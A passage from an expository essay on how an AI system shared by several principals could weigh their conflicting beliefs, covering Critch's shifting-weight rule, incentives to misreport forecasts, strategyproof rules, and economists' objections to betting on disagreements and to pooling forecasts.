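Each party gains 2 points by reporting 50%, whatever the other does. If both do it, the robot sees no disagreement and splits the cake, and each loses the 7 points the agreement would have provided. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does.

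The reviewer was right about influence. Alice expects to end up with 0.82 of it if she is honest and only 0.79 if she reports 50%, but the lie gets her more cake.

Beliefs that no observation will test are even easier to misreport. Critch notes that players might alter their reported beliefs to exaggerate how much the machine's decisions affect them. Alice could claim to believe that a whole cake would cure her illness and half a cake would do nothing. If the machine never observes her health, she loses no influence by making this claim.

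### Why the logarithmic score doesn't help

Proper scoring rules are a well-known way to reward honest forecasts. A scoring rule grades forecasters by the probability they gave to what happened, and it is proper if they expect to score best by reporting what they believe. The logarithmic rule, which uses the logarithm of that probability as the score, is proper. Alice would expect a score of −0.33 if she reported her actual belief of 90%, and −0.69 if she reported 50%. The shifting-weight rule adds this score to the logarithm of her weight, before rescaling, but this does not guarantee that honesty is her best strategy.

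*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) explains why this fails. Scoring rules assume that forecasters care only about their score. If they also care about the decision their forecast leads to, they may accept a worse score to get a decision they prefer. In Boutilier's example, a mayor deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or rent a banquet hall consults a weather forecaster who is related to the hall's owner. Alice has the same conflict of interest, since she cares about her score only for its effect on the cake she gets.

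Paying Alice a separate bonus for accuracy would help in some cases. A report just below 55% lowers her expected score by about 0.29 and gains her 2 points of cake, so a bonus of 7 points per unit of score would keep her honest. But suppose she believed that red was 56% likely. An honest report would give Bob the green cake and leave her expecting 16.8 points. Reporting 54% would raise this to 25.6 and lower her expected score by less than 0.001. This close to the tipping point, the bonus would have to be more than 8,800 points per unit of score to keep her honest.

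Boutilier solves this with a payment that depends on the decision as well as the forecast. One version pays the forecaster the difference between what they got and what they would have got from the decision they like best under the forecast they reported. If the mayor chooses the park, the forecaster still receives the value of the lost kickback, so they have no reason to lie. But the mayor has to know how much the forecaster stands to gain. If she is unsure, she can only limit the incentive to lie and the damage it does.

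Principals who share a machine would find this hard to use. Their utilities are also self-reported, so they could lie about how much compensation they need. And when both want the whole cake, someone has to pay the one who doesn't get it.

### Rules under which nobody gains by lying

Bahel and Sprumont (2020), in *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts*, worked out which rules are strategyproof, meaning that nobody can ever gain by misreporting their beliefs or utilities, whatever the others report. They also require that if everyone has the same favourite plan, the rule chooses it.

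Their example is a city council that has to choose a site for an airport and lets the choice depend on a horse race. With two councillors, Ann and Bob, and two horses, the strategyproof rules have these forms:

- **Fixed control.** Ann chooses the site if horse 1 wins, and Bob chooses if horse 2 wins. One of them may also control both cases.
- **One side picks.** Ann gets control in whichever case she thinks likelier, and Bob gets the other.
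- **Swap by consent.** Each starts with control in one case, and they swap if both think the other's case is likelier.

With more horses and councillors, the council can divide the possible winners into groups and use one of these rules within each group. Bahel and Sprumont prove that no other rules of this kind exist when there are at least three possible outcomes and people may rank them in any order.

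The swap rule works well for Alice and Bob. Suppose Alice starts with control over a green cake and Bob with control over a red one, so each expects 3. Both want to swap, and afterwards each expects 27, as under the colour policy. Neither can gain by lying, because refusing the swap would leave them with the colour they think less likely.

But the rule ignores how strongly they disagree, and it never chooses a compromise. The table compares it with the shifting-weight rule when Alice and Bob report honestly, have equal weights, and are equally confident in opposite colours.

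| Confidence in own colour | Each expects, shifting weights | Each expects, swap rule |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 20 | 15.3 |
| 60% | 20 | 18 |
| 70% | 21 | 21 |
| 90% | 27 | 27 |

A strategyproof rule of this kind always chooses somebody's favourite outcome. Suppose Ann values three airport sites at 1, 0.99 and 0, and Bob values them at 0, 0.99 and 1. The middle site is nearly perfect for both, but the council can't choose it, because then Ann or Bob could gain in some other case by exaggerating how much they dislike the other's favourite.

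Bahel and Sprumont conclude that only dictatorships are both strategyproof and ex ante Pareto optimal. This settles a question that Critch left open, at least for this strict standard of honesty. The shifting-weight rule with positive weights is ex ante Pareto optimal and isn't a dictatorship, so if the parties' preferences can take any form, a party can sometimes gain by lying, and asking for the forecasts in a different way wouldn't change this.

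The problem is easier when everyone knows that Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, because more rules are then strategyproof, including always cutting the cake in half. Designers can also settle for making honesty the best policy on average, but then they need statistical information about the parties' preferences.

People may also fail to see that honesty is in their interest. Panda and Pramanik (2026), in *Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts*, require that the worst result of an honest answer be at least as good as the best result of a lie. Only dictatorships meet this standard. Even fixed control fails, because whoever answers first doesn't know what the other will choose. Ann may be honest and see Bob pick the site she hates, or lie and see him pick the one she loves. Her lie doesn't affect Bob's choice, but she has to think it through to realise that.

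### Getting usable numbers

Even honest principals may struggle to supply exact probabilities. One reviewer of the paper by Desai and colleagues doubted that people would be willing or able to state their beliefs precisely enough, and another pointed to planning methods that work with imprecise probabilities. A range is often enough. If Bob reports 10%, every forecast from Alice above 55% leads to the same policy, so she could simply report "between 70% and 95%". A drafter could work out the policy across each principal's range and ask for a more exact figure only if the policy changes within it.

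The machine could also infer beliefs from behaviour. Critch thinks it should probably learn the principals' priors as well as their utilities. His model is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns what a person wants by watching and being taught. Learning both at once is harder, because the same behaviour can reflect either. Someone who carries an umbrella may expect rain or may just hate getting wet, and the difference matters under the shifting-weight rule because only the forecast affects influence. Principals who know the machine is watching could also act in ways that mislead it.

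People also change their beliefs by thinking, without seeing anything new. Critch told Filan that this is a major shortcoming of the framework, because a perfect Bayesian would need infinite computation, which no real person or computer has. If Alice finds a mistake in her model a week after signing, the robot will go on scoring her by forecasts she no longer believes. The agreement shouldn't let her rewrite old forecasts, since she could then claim to have predicted whatever happened. It could let her change forecasts for observations that haven't arrived yet, without undoing the shifts in influence that have already occurred between her and Bob. But Bob couldn't be sure whether she had found a mistake or received a tip.

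## Deciding whether predictions should buy influence

Suppose Alice and Bob have shared all their evidence and reported their forecasts honestly, and Alice still thinks red is 90% likely while Bob thinks it is 10% likely. Their robot has to shift influence between them only if ex ante Pareto optimality is the right standard for people whose beliefs conflict. Critch's theorem assumes this standard, but many economists reject it for such cases, and Critch also has doubts about it.

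### The case for allowing the bet

Alice and Bob both want the colour policy. They understand it, they know that they disagree, and nobody else bears the consequences. Anyone who makes the robot cut the cake in half overrules both of its owners. Critch argues that principals must accept shifting priorities, or they will miss possible improvements when they choose the machine's policy.

When the parties leave improvements unused, one of them is also more likely to prefer their outside option. In the interview with Filan, Critch treated outside options as random variables because neither side knows exactly what the other could get elsewhere. Suppose the value of each option is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 30, independently of the other. Alice and Bob would then both accept the colour policy 81% of the time, but an even split only 44% of the time.

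It is less clear that people like such deals. Negotiators call a deal whose terms depend on a future event a contingent agreement. In 2005 the psychologists Laura Kray, Leigh Thompson and Allan Lind found that a problem-solving approach made negotiators more likely to construct one. So people may need some help to find a bet that suits both sides. Even with that help, they might not accept a machine that keeps settling bets for years.

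### Critch's reservations

The theorem describes what ex ante Pareto optimal policies look like, but Critch does not recommend the rule. He told Filan that the theorem is partly a negative result: "I don't think that's how you should do things."

But people may sign because of their mistakes. Bob likes the colour policy because he expects green cakes. If the cakes are red, he agreed to a deal that went well for Alice and badly for him because of a false belief, and if the machine runs for years, he keeps losing. Critch sees a trade-off in which letting people bet on their disagreements makes them more likely to cooperate but is unfair to whoever was mistaken when they signed. Fixed weights give up some of that cooperation, and Critch would combine them with a separate fairness constraint. In 2020 Critch did not yet know how to balance cooperation and fairness.

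Filan asked how the work could make the world worse. Critch replied that one unlikely way was for someone to simply take the formula and run it. Everyone would sign up happily because the deal looked great by their own beliefs, and some would "end up getting really screwed over".

Filan also pointed out that the stock market rewards better forecasts and seems to be a stable institution. Critch, who has worked in finance, thinks the market does some good but objected that it keeps giving more to those who can afford to predict well. Filan replied that ordinary investors can do reasonably well without predicting anything by buying an index fund, which owns a little of everything, but Critch responded that nobody becomes a billionaire that way.

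A machine shared by many principals could offer them an option similar to an index fund. If Bob submits the average of everyone else's forecasts, weighted by influence, his influence never changes, because he predicts exactly as well as the average. A small country without a forecasting staff could protect its influence this way. The machine would then also use the average forecast to judge what is good for that country, which may be better or worse than using the country's own forecast. With only two principals, the method is not much use because Bob would have to adopt Alice's forecast.

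### Agreeing for opposite reasons

The economists' main objection is that Alice and Bob's agreement is spurious unanimity. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that the Pareto principle wrongly gives the same authority to people who agree for the same reasons and people who agree for different ones.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the standard example, in which two gentlemen agree to fight a duel that either could refuse. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. Each therefore expects a utility of at least $0.85\times1-0.15\times5=0.1$ from the duel. But one of them will die, so their utilities will add up to −4 whoever wins. If they had the same forecast, at least one of them would refuse to fight.

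Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler conclude only that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it. They do not claim that the duel should not take place.

Larger groups can agree in this way too. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a vote on an amendment. Some voters favour the amendment and think that more than two thirds of the others do as well. The rest oppose it and think that more than two thirds are on their side. Everybody therefore supports a two-thirds rule for the vote. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, mentions two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident. Two governments might choose to race each other to build AI for the same reason, so the objection applies to some of the alternatives to a shared machine as well as to the bets the machine would settle.

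### Whether a forecast is like a taste

People often trade because their tastes differ, and hardly anyone objects. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) compare two trades to show why trading on different beliefs might be different. In the first, someone who prefers apples swaps fruit with someone who prefers bananas. In the second, Ann and Bill each bet a dollar on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann thinks the probability is two thirds and Bill thinks it is one third, so each expects to end up with $1.33.

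The two trades are mathematically the same. But the fruit lovers can both be right about what they like, while Ann's and Bill's probabilities can't both be right. This gives an outsider good reason to question the bet, but not anyone's taste in fruit.

This argument assumes that probabilities are more than a convenient description of how someone chooses. Some theorists disagree, and hold that it makes no sense to treat differences in probability differently from differences in utility. Gilboa and colleagues (2014) accept that this view is coherent but find it unhelpful. People who plan to retire to Greenland in twenty years would like an expert's estimate of how warm it will be, but would not ask an expert what temperature to enjoy. People also call a forecast unreasonable much more readily than a taste.

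Their view fits the shared machine well, because the machine revises each principal's beliefs when evidence arrives but doesn't change their utility functions. Critch made a related point to Filan, that we try not to disturb people's preferences but can give them information that changes their beliefs.

A defender of the rule can still say that adults have a right to act on their own forecasts, even bad ones. This reply is strong for a couple with a household robot but, as the 2014 paper points out, much weaker for institutions. A pension fund could hardly excuse earning half the market's returns by saying that it had adopted an unusually optimistic belief on its members' behalf. Governments are in a similar position, because officials would make the forecasts and citizens would live with the results. Consent is therefore a weaker defence for the two nations in Critch's motivating example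 than for Alice and Bob.

### Looking for one belief that suits everybody

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler propose a test that separates bets from other trades. A change passes if everyone it affects prefers it under their own beliefs, and if they would all still prefer it under some single belief, which none of them has to hold.

The move from an even split to the colour policy fails because no single forecast makes it a gain for both Alice and Bob. Let $p$ be the probability of red. Alice gains only if $30p>20$, which requires $p$ to be above two thirds. Bob gains only if $30(1-p)>20$, which requires the probability of green to be above two thirds. If red and green are equally likely, the colour policy is worth 15 to each, compared with 20 for the split.

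A theorem in the 2014 paper gives a quicker check. A change fails the test if, under some weighting of the people involved, their average utility does not rise in any possible case. With equal weights, the average is 15 under the colour policy and 20 under the split, whether the cake is red or green.

The second part of the test uses only the parties' utilities, which helps in practice when they might lie about their forecasts. A drafter could ask them to name one forecast under which a proposed clause would benefit everybody. The 2014 paper describes a hypothetical case in which financial regulators do something similar with large trades.

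Many agreements between people who disagree would pass. In one of the paper's examples, Agnes thinks her idea for a company is 90% likely to succeed, while Barry, an investor, thinks the chance is 30%. Barry is still willing to invest a million dollars for half of a possible ten-million-dollar profit. They would both make this deal if they shared Agnes's forecast, so it doesn't depend on their disagreement. The medical experts' advance agreement to follow the results of three tests would also pass, because it was better than the existing procedure whichever theory was true.

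The result also depends on what the parties would do without a deal. If Alice and Bob would get nothing, the colour policy passes the test, since both would gain from it at even odds. But they might instead race for the cake, with each losing 2 points by racing, win or lose, and each 80% sure of winning. Each then expects $0.8\times30-2=22$ from the race, so neither will accept an even split, but both will accept the colour policy, which each values at 27. The policy also passes the test in this case. If both the race and the colour were fifty-fifty, the policy would be worth 15 to each and the race only 13, because the policy is a bet that avoids the 2-point loss.

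This is easily overlooked in the debate, because the economists usually compare a bet with a safe alternative. Critch's nations may not have one.

The test has a loophole. Suppose the colour policy also promised Alice and Bob a whole cake each if the camera reported blue, a result both consider impossible. The bet would then pass, because it would suit them both if they believed blue was very likely. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler recognise this problem and warn that the list of possible cases needs care. A drafter could also limit the test to forecasts that lie between those of the parties.

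### Adding up the gains and losses

*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) starts with a bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson. Joe was 90% sure that a pillow had a natural filling, and Bob was 90% sure that it didn't. They bet 100 dollars. To settle the bet they had to cut the pillow open, and the winner would pay 50 dollars for a new one. Each expected to gain 35 dollars, but together they were certain to lose the 50 dollars spent on replacing the pillow.

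One criterion compares the total utility of two policies under each person's forecast and under every weighted average of those forecasts. A policy is superior if it does at least as well as the other under all of them and better under at least one, so the comparison doesn't require knowing which forecast is correct.

For the cake, the total is 40 under an even split and 30 under the colour policy, whatever the odds, so the even split is superior. The No-Betting-Pareto test does not rank the even split above the colour policy, because Alice and Bob both prefer the colour policy by their own beliefs, but it does not rank the colour policy higher either.

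The total can fall further, to about 16, if the shifting-weight rule leads the robot to give up almost 7 points of each person's utility to find out the colour, which would in effect be cutting the pillow open.

A simple total gives Alice and Bob equal weight, which they may not have agreed to. A second version of the criterion avoids this. Under it, a policy is inefficient if, for each forecast, some alternative is better for one of them and no worse for the other. If Alice's forecast is right, the colour policy is worth 27 to her and 3 to Bob. The robot could instead ignore the colour, give Alice the whole cake with 70% probability and otherwise split it, which would be worth 27 to her and 6 to Bob. Similar improvements exist for every forecast between theirs, so the colour policy is inefficient by this version too.

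This depends on how much people value half a cake. Two halves are worth 40 in total and one whole cake is worth 30, so a winner-takes-all bet loses 10 points. If each half were worth 12, the colour policy would have the higher total and would pass both tests.

Sometimes the criterion gives no answer. Suppose Bob thinks the pillow is poisonous and that destroying it would be worth 100 dollars. The bet's total payoff is then positive under Bob's forecast but negative under Joe's. Brunnermeier and colleagues recommend not intervening in such cases.

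They call their approach "collective paternalism" and limit it to cases where a planner is sure that somebody's beliefs are distorted, for example by overconfidence. They exclude people who simply start from different priors, as the principals do in Critch's theory. Two governments also have no planner above them. The governments could apply the criterion themselves when drafting, but they would first have to admit that at least one of them is probably wrong.

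### Why no ordinary Bayesian will do

Mongin's 1995 theorem shows that the robot cannot use one forecast somewhere between Alice's and Bob's, and one utility function that counts them both, to maximise expected utility as a single person would, unless it serves only one of them or ignores some preferences they share. The 2004 paper by Gilboa and colleagues also credits Hylland and Zeckhauser with a result of this kind in 1979, and Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish reached a similar conclusion about pairs of decision-makers in 1989.

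The cake shows why. To respect every shared preference, the robot has to maximise a weighted sum of what Alice and Bob expect, each by their own beliefs. If their starting weights are $w^A$ and $w^B$, the ratio of her priority to his has to be

$$\frac{9w^A}{w^B}\ \text{ after red}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{w^A}{9w^B}\ \text{ after green}$$

An ordinary Bayesian has one utility function, and neither Alice nor Bob cares about the colour, so the ratio should be the same in both cases. But the two ratios differ by a factor of 81 unless one of the weights is zero.

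The impossibility theorems assume that utility depends only on outcomes. They don't apply to Critch's hidden coin, because the machine's utility also depends on the state of the world, which includes the result of the toss. The machine is still a consistent Bayesian about the coin and the cake together.

Pivato and Tchouante (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, note that utilities can reasonably depend on the state, but that this makes it unclear which beliefs lie behind someone's choices. The coin example has this problem. If you double Alice's utilities and halve the ratio of her starting weight to Bob's, the machine behaves as before, so its probability for the coin does not measure a belief.

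Some economists have made the same choice as Critch. Pivato and Tchouante report that Duffie and Sprumont both reject weakening the Pareto condition, and that Sprumont keeps it at full strength. As a result, the group no longer maximises expected utility in the ordinary way. This is less of a drawback for the shared machine than it sounds, because the machine still updates its combined model by Bayes' rule and has no reason to abandon its plan halfway. However, the weight it gives each party is not fixed.

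### Pooling forecasts and keeping the weights fixed

The other option is to weaken the Pareto condition. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler apply it only to choices between prospects whose probabilities everybody agrees on. They prove that the group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, and its forecast a weighted sum of their forecasts. Further conditions rule out negative weights. For Alice and Bob, equal weights give a forecast of 50% for red and an even split of the cake.

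The pooled forecast makes no difference to that cake, because nobody's enjoyment depends on the colour. The forecast matters when the robot has to act on it. Suppose one of two shops has a cake each day, and the robot can visit only one. Alice thinks the first shop has it 90% of the time, and Bob thinks the second does. The robot needs a joint forecast to decide where to go, and with fixed equal weights it will split whatever it brings home.

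Averaging becomes awkward when evidence arrives. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows this with another duel. Both men value winning at 1, but the first values dying at −5 and the second values it at 0. The second man might win because he is stronger or because he has a better weapon. Then everybody learns that he does not have a better weapon.

| | First man's chance, before | Value of duel, before | First man's chance, after | Value of duel, after |
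|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 85% | 0.10 | 94% | 0.67 |
| Second man | 15% | 0.85 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Average of their current forecasts | 50% | −0.75 | 72% | −0.19 |
| First average, updated by Bayes' rule | 50% | −0.75 | 83% | 0.08 |
| Geometric average | 51% | −0.74 | 80% | 0.01 |

After the news, a group that averages its members' current forecasts still rejects the duel, while a group that started with the same average and updated it by Bayes' rule would accept. The first group is therefore not updating by Bayes' rule, and others could exploit it through a series of bets that it is sure to lose overall.

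Dietrich's solution keeps the weighted sum of utilities but combines the forecasts geometrically. For two people with equal weights, you multiply their probabilities for each possibility, take the square root and rescale the results to sum to one. The group then reaches the same probabilities whether it combines forecasts before or after updating on new evidence. Dietrich proves that no other method produces a group that both maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule. The proof assumes a minimal Pareto condition and continuity, and excludes the case of exactly two possible states.

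A machine with a memory can more simply average the principals' starting models once and then update the result. Dietrich's theorem doesn't cover this, because it requires the group's beliefs to depend only on its members' current beliefs. In the duel, the first man had given the news a probability of 90% and the second man 30%, so updating the average shifts their weights from equal to 75% and 25%. The shifting-weight rule gives the same weights, but here they apply only to the forecasts. A principal who predicts well gains more influence over the machine's forecasts, while everyone's wishes count as much as before.

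In the two-shop example, suppose the cake is in the first shop on day one. The pooled forecast for that shop rises from 50% to 82%, so the robot goes there the next day and splits any cake it finds. If Alice's forecast is right, Bob can expect 18 points a day from then on. Under the shifting-weight rule, the robot would go to the same shop but give the whole cake to Alice.

### What pooling can get wrong

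Averaging people's probabilities can lose information that they hold collectively. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) discusses this problem, which Mongin and Pivato call complementary ignorance. In a version with three horses, Alice knows that horse 1 can't win and Bob knows that horse 2 can't. Each gives horse 3 a probability of one half, so each would be indifferent between betting on it and betting against it. An ordinary average also gives horse 3 one half, even though Alice and Bob together know that it will win. The geometric average gets this right because it gives zero to any horse that either person rules out.

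*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) adds that anyone who knew the parties' beliefs well enough to average them would also know what each party had ruled out, and could pool that information directly. *Support for geometric pooling* finds that the geometric method agrees with Bayesian pooling of private information under certain assumptions, including a common prior, which Critch's principals lack.

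The same feature is dangerous if someone rules a possibility out by mistake. In the FrozenLake experiment, Principal 1 was certain that the ice was not slippery. A geometric average would have made the machine certain too, whatever Principal 2 thought. With an ordinary average, the machine could still have learned otherwise.

Pooling also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If Alice gives the first shop 90% and Bob gives it 30%, the average is 60%, and the robot goes there. Bob can report 0% and bring the average down to 45%. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* mentions a similar definition of manipulation, as an attempt to bring the joint belief closer to one's own. If the robot adjusts people's influence by how well they predict, Bob will lose his the first time the cake is in the first shop, because he reported 0%. This discourages exaggeration only about things the robot will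 observe.

Pivato and Tchouante think that forming a joint forecast should be treated separately from weighing people's utilities. The first is a problem about knowledge and the second a problem of ethics, so there is no reason why one theorem should settle both. In *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence*, Pivato (2022) applies the Pareto principle only to preferences that remain stable in the long run as people learn. This excludes Bob's preference for the colour policy, which he would lose on learning that the cake was red. Even this weak principle forces a planner to maximise a weighted sum of utilities, but it puts almost no constraint on the planner's beliefs.

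The principals of a shared machine could therefore negotiate fixed weights for their interests and choose the forecasting method on its merits, perhaps using outside forecasters. They could also keep several forecasts without choosing between them. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) studies groups that hold a set of beliefs instead of one, and describes an earlier result in which every belief in the set must be a weighted average of the members' beliefs. For the cake's colour, the set could run from 10% to 90%.

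### Full betting, capped betting or pooled forecasts

A designer can let the principals bet without limit, cap what each can lose, or pool their forecasts and keep the weights fixed. The table compares these options for the original cake. In the capped version, the guaranteed minimum is 10 points. This is the minimum described earlier as a way to stop the loser from leaving. The last column is again based on the assumption that each outside option is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 30.

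| | Each expects, by own beliefs | Worth to each at even odds | Loser gets | Total | Chance that both accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full betting | 27 | 15 | 0 | 30 | 81% |
| Capped betting | 23.5 | 17.5 | 10 | 35 | 61% |
| Pooled forecasts, fixed weights | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 44% |

Each step down the table makes the outcome better for the loser but the deal harder to reach, which is Critch's trade-off. How much Alice and Bob lose by pooling depends mostly on what they would do without a deal. If they would cut the cake in half anyway, the bet only adds risk, and the economists' objection seems right. But if they would otherwise race, refusing every bet could leave them both worse off than the bet would.

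When the parties will agree only if the deal includes a bet, the bet can be partial. In the race example, each party needed at least 22 points by their own beliefs. With a guaranteed minimum of 14, each expects 22.1, which is just enough. The robot would split the cake evenly 70% of the time and otherwise give it all to whoever was right. If both are equally likely to be right, this is worth 18.5 to each of them, slightly less than an even split. However, both have an incentive to overstate what they would get without a deal, and the more they overstate it, the more the robot has to bet.

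The parties need not make the same choice for every disagreement. Two governments could agree to follow the results of a safety test, even if they predict different results, since both want the system to be safe. They could pool their forecasts about the economy, and ignore noise in the machine's cameras when calculating how much influence each government has.
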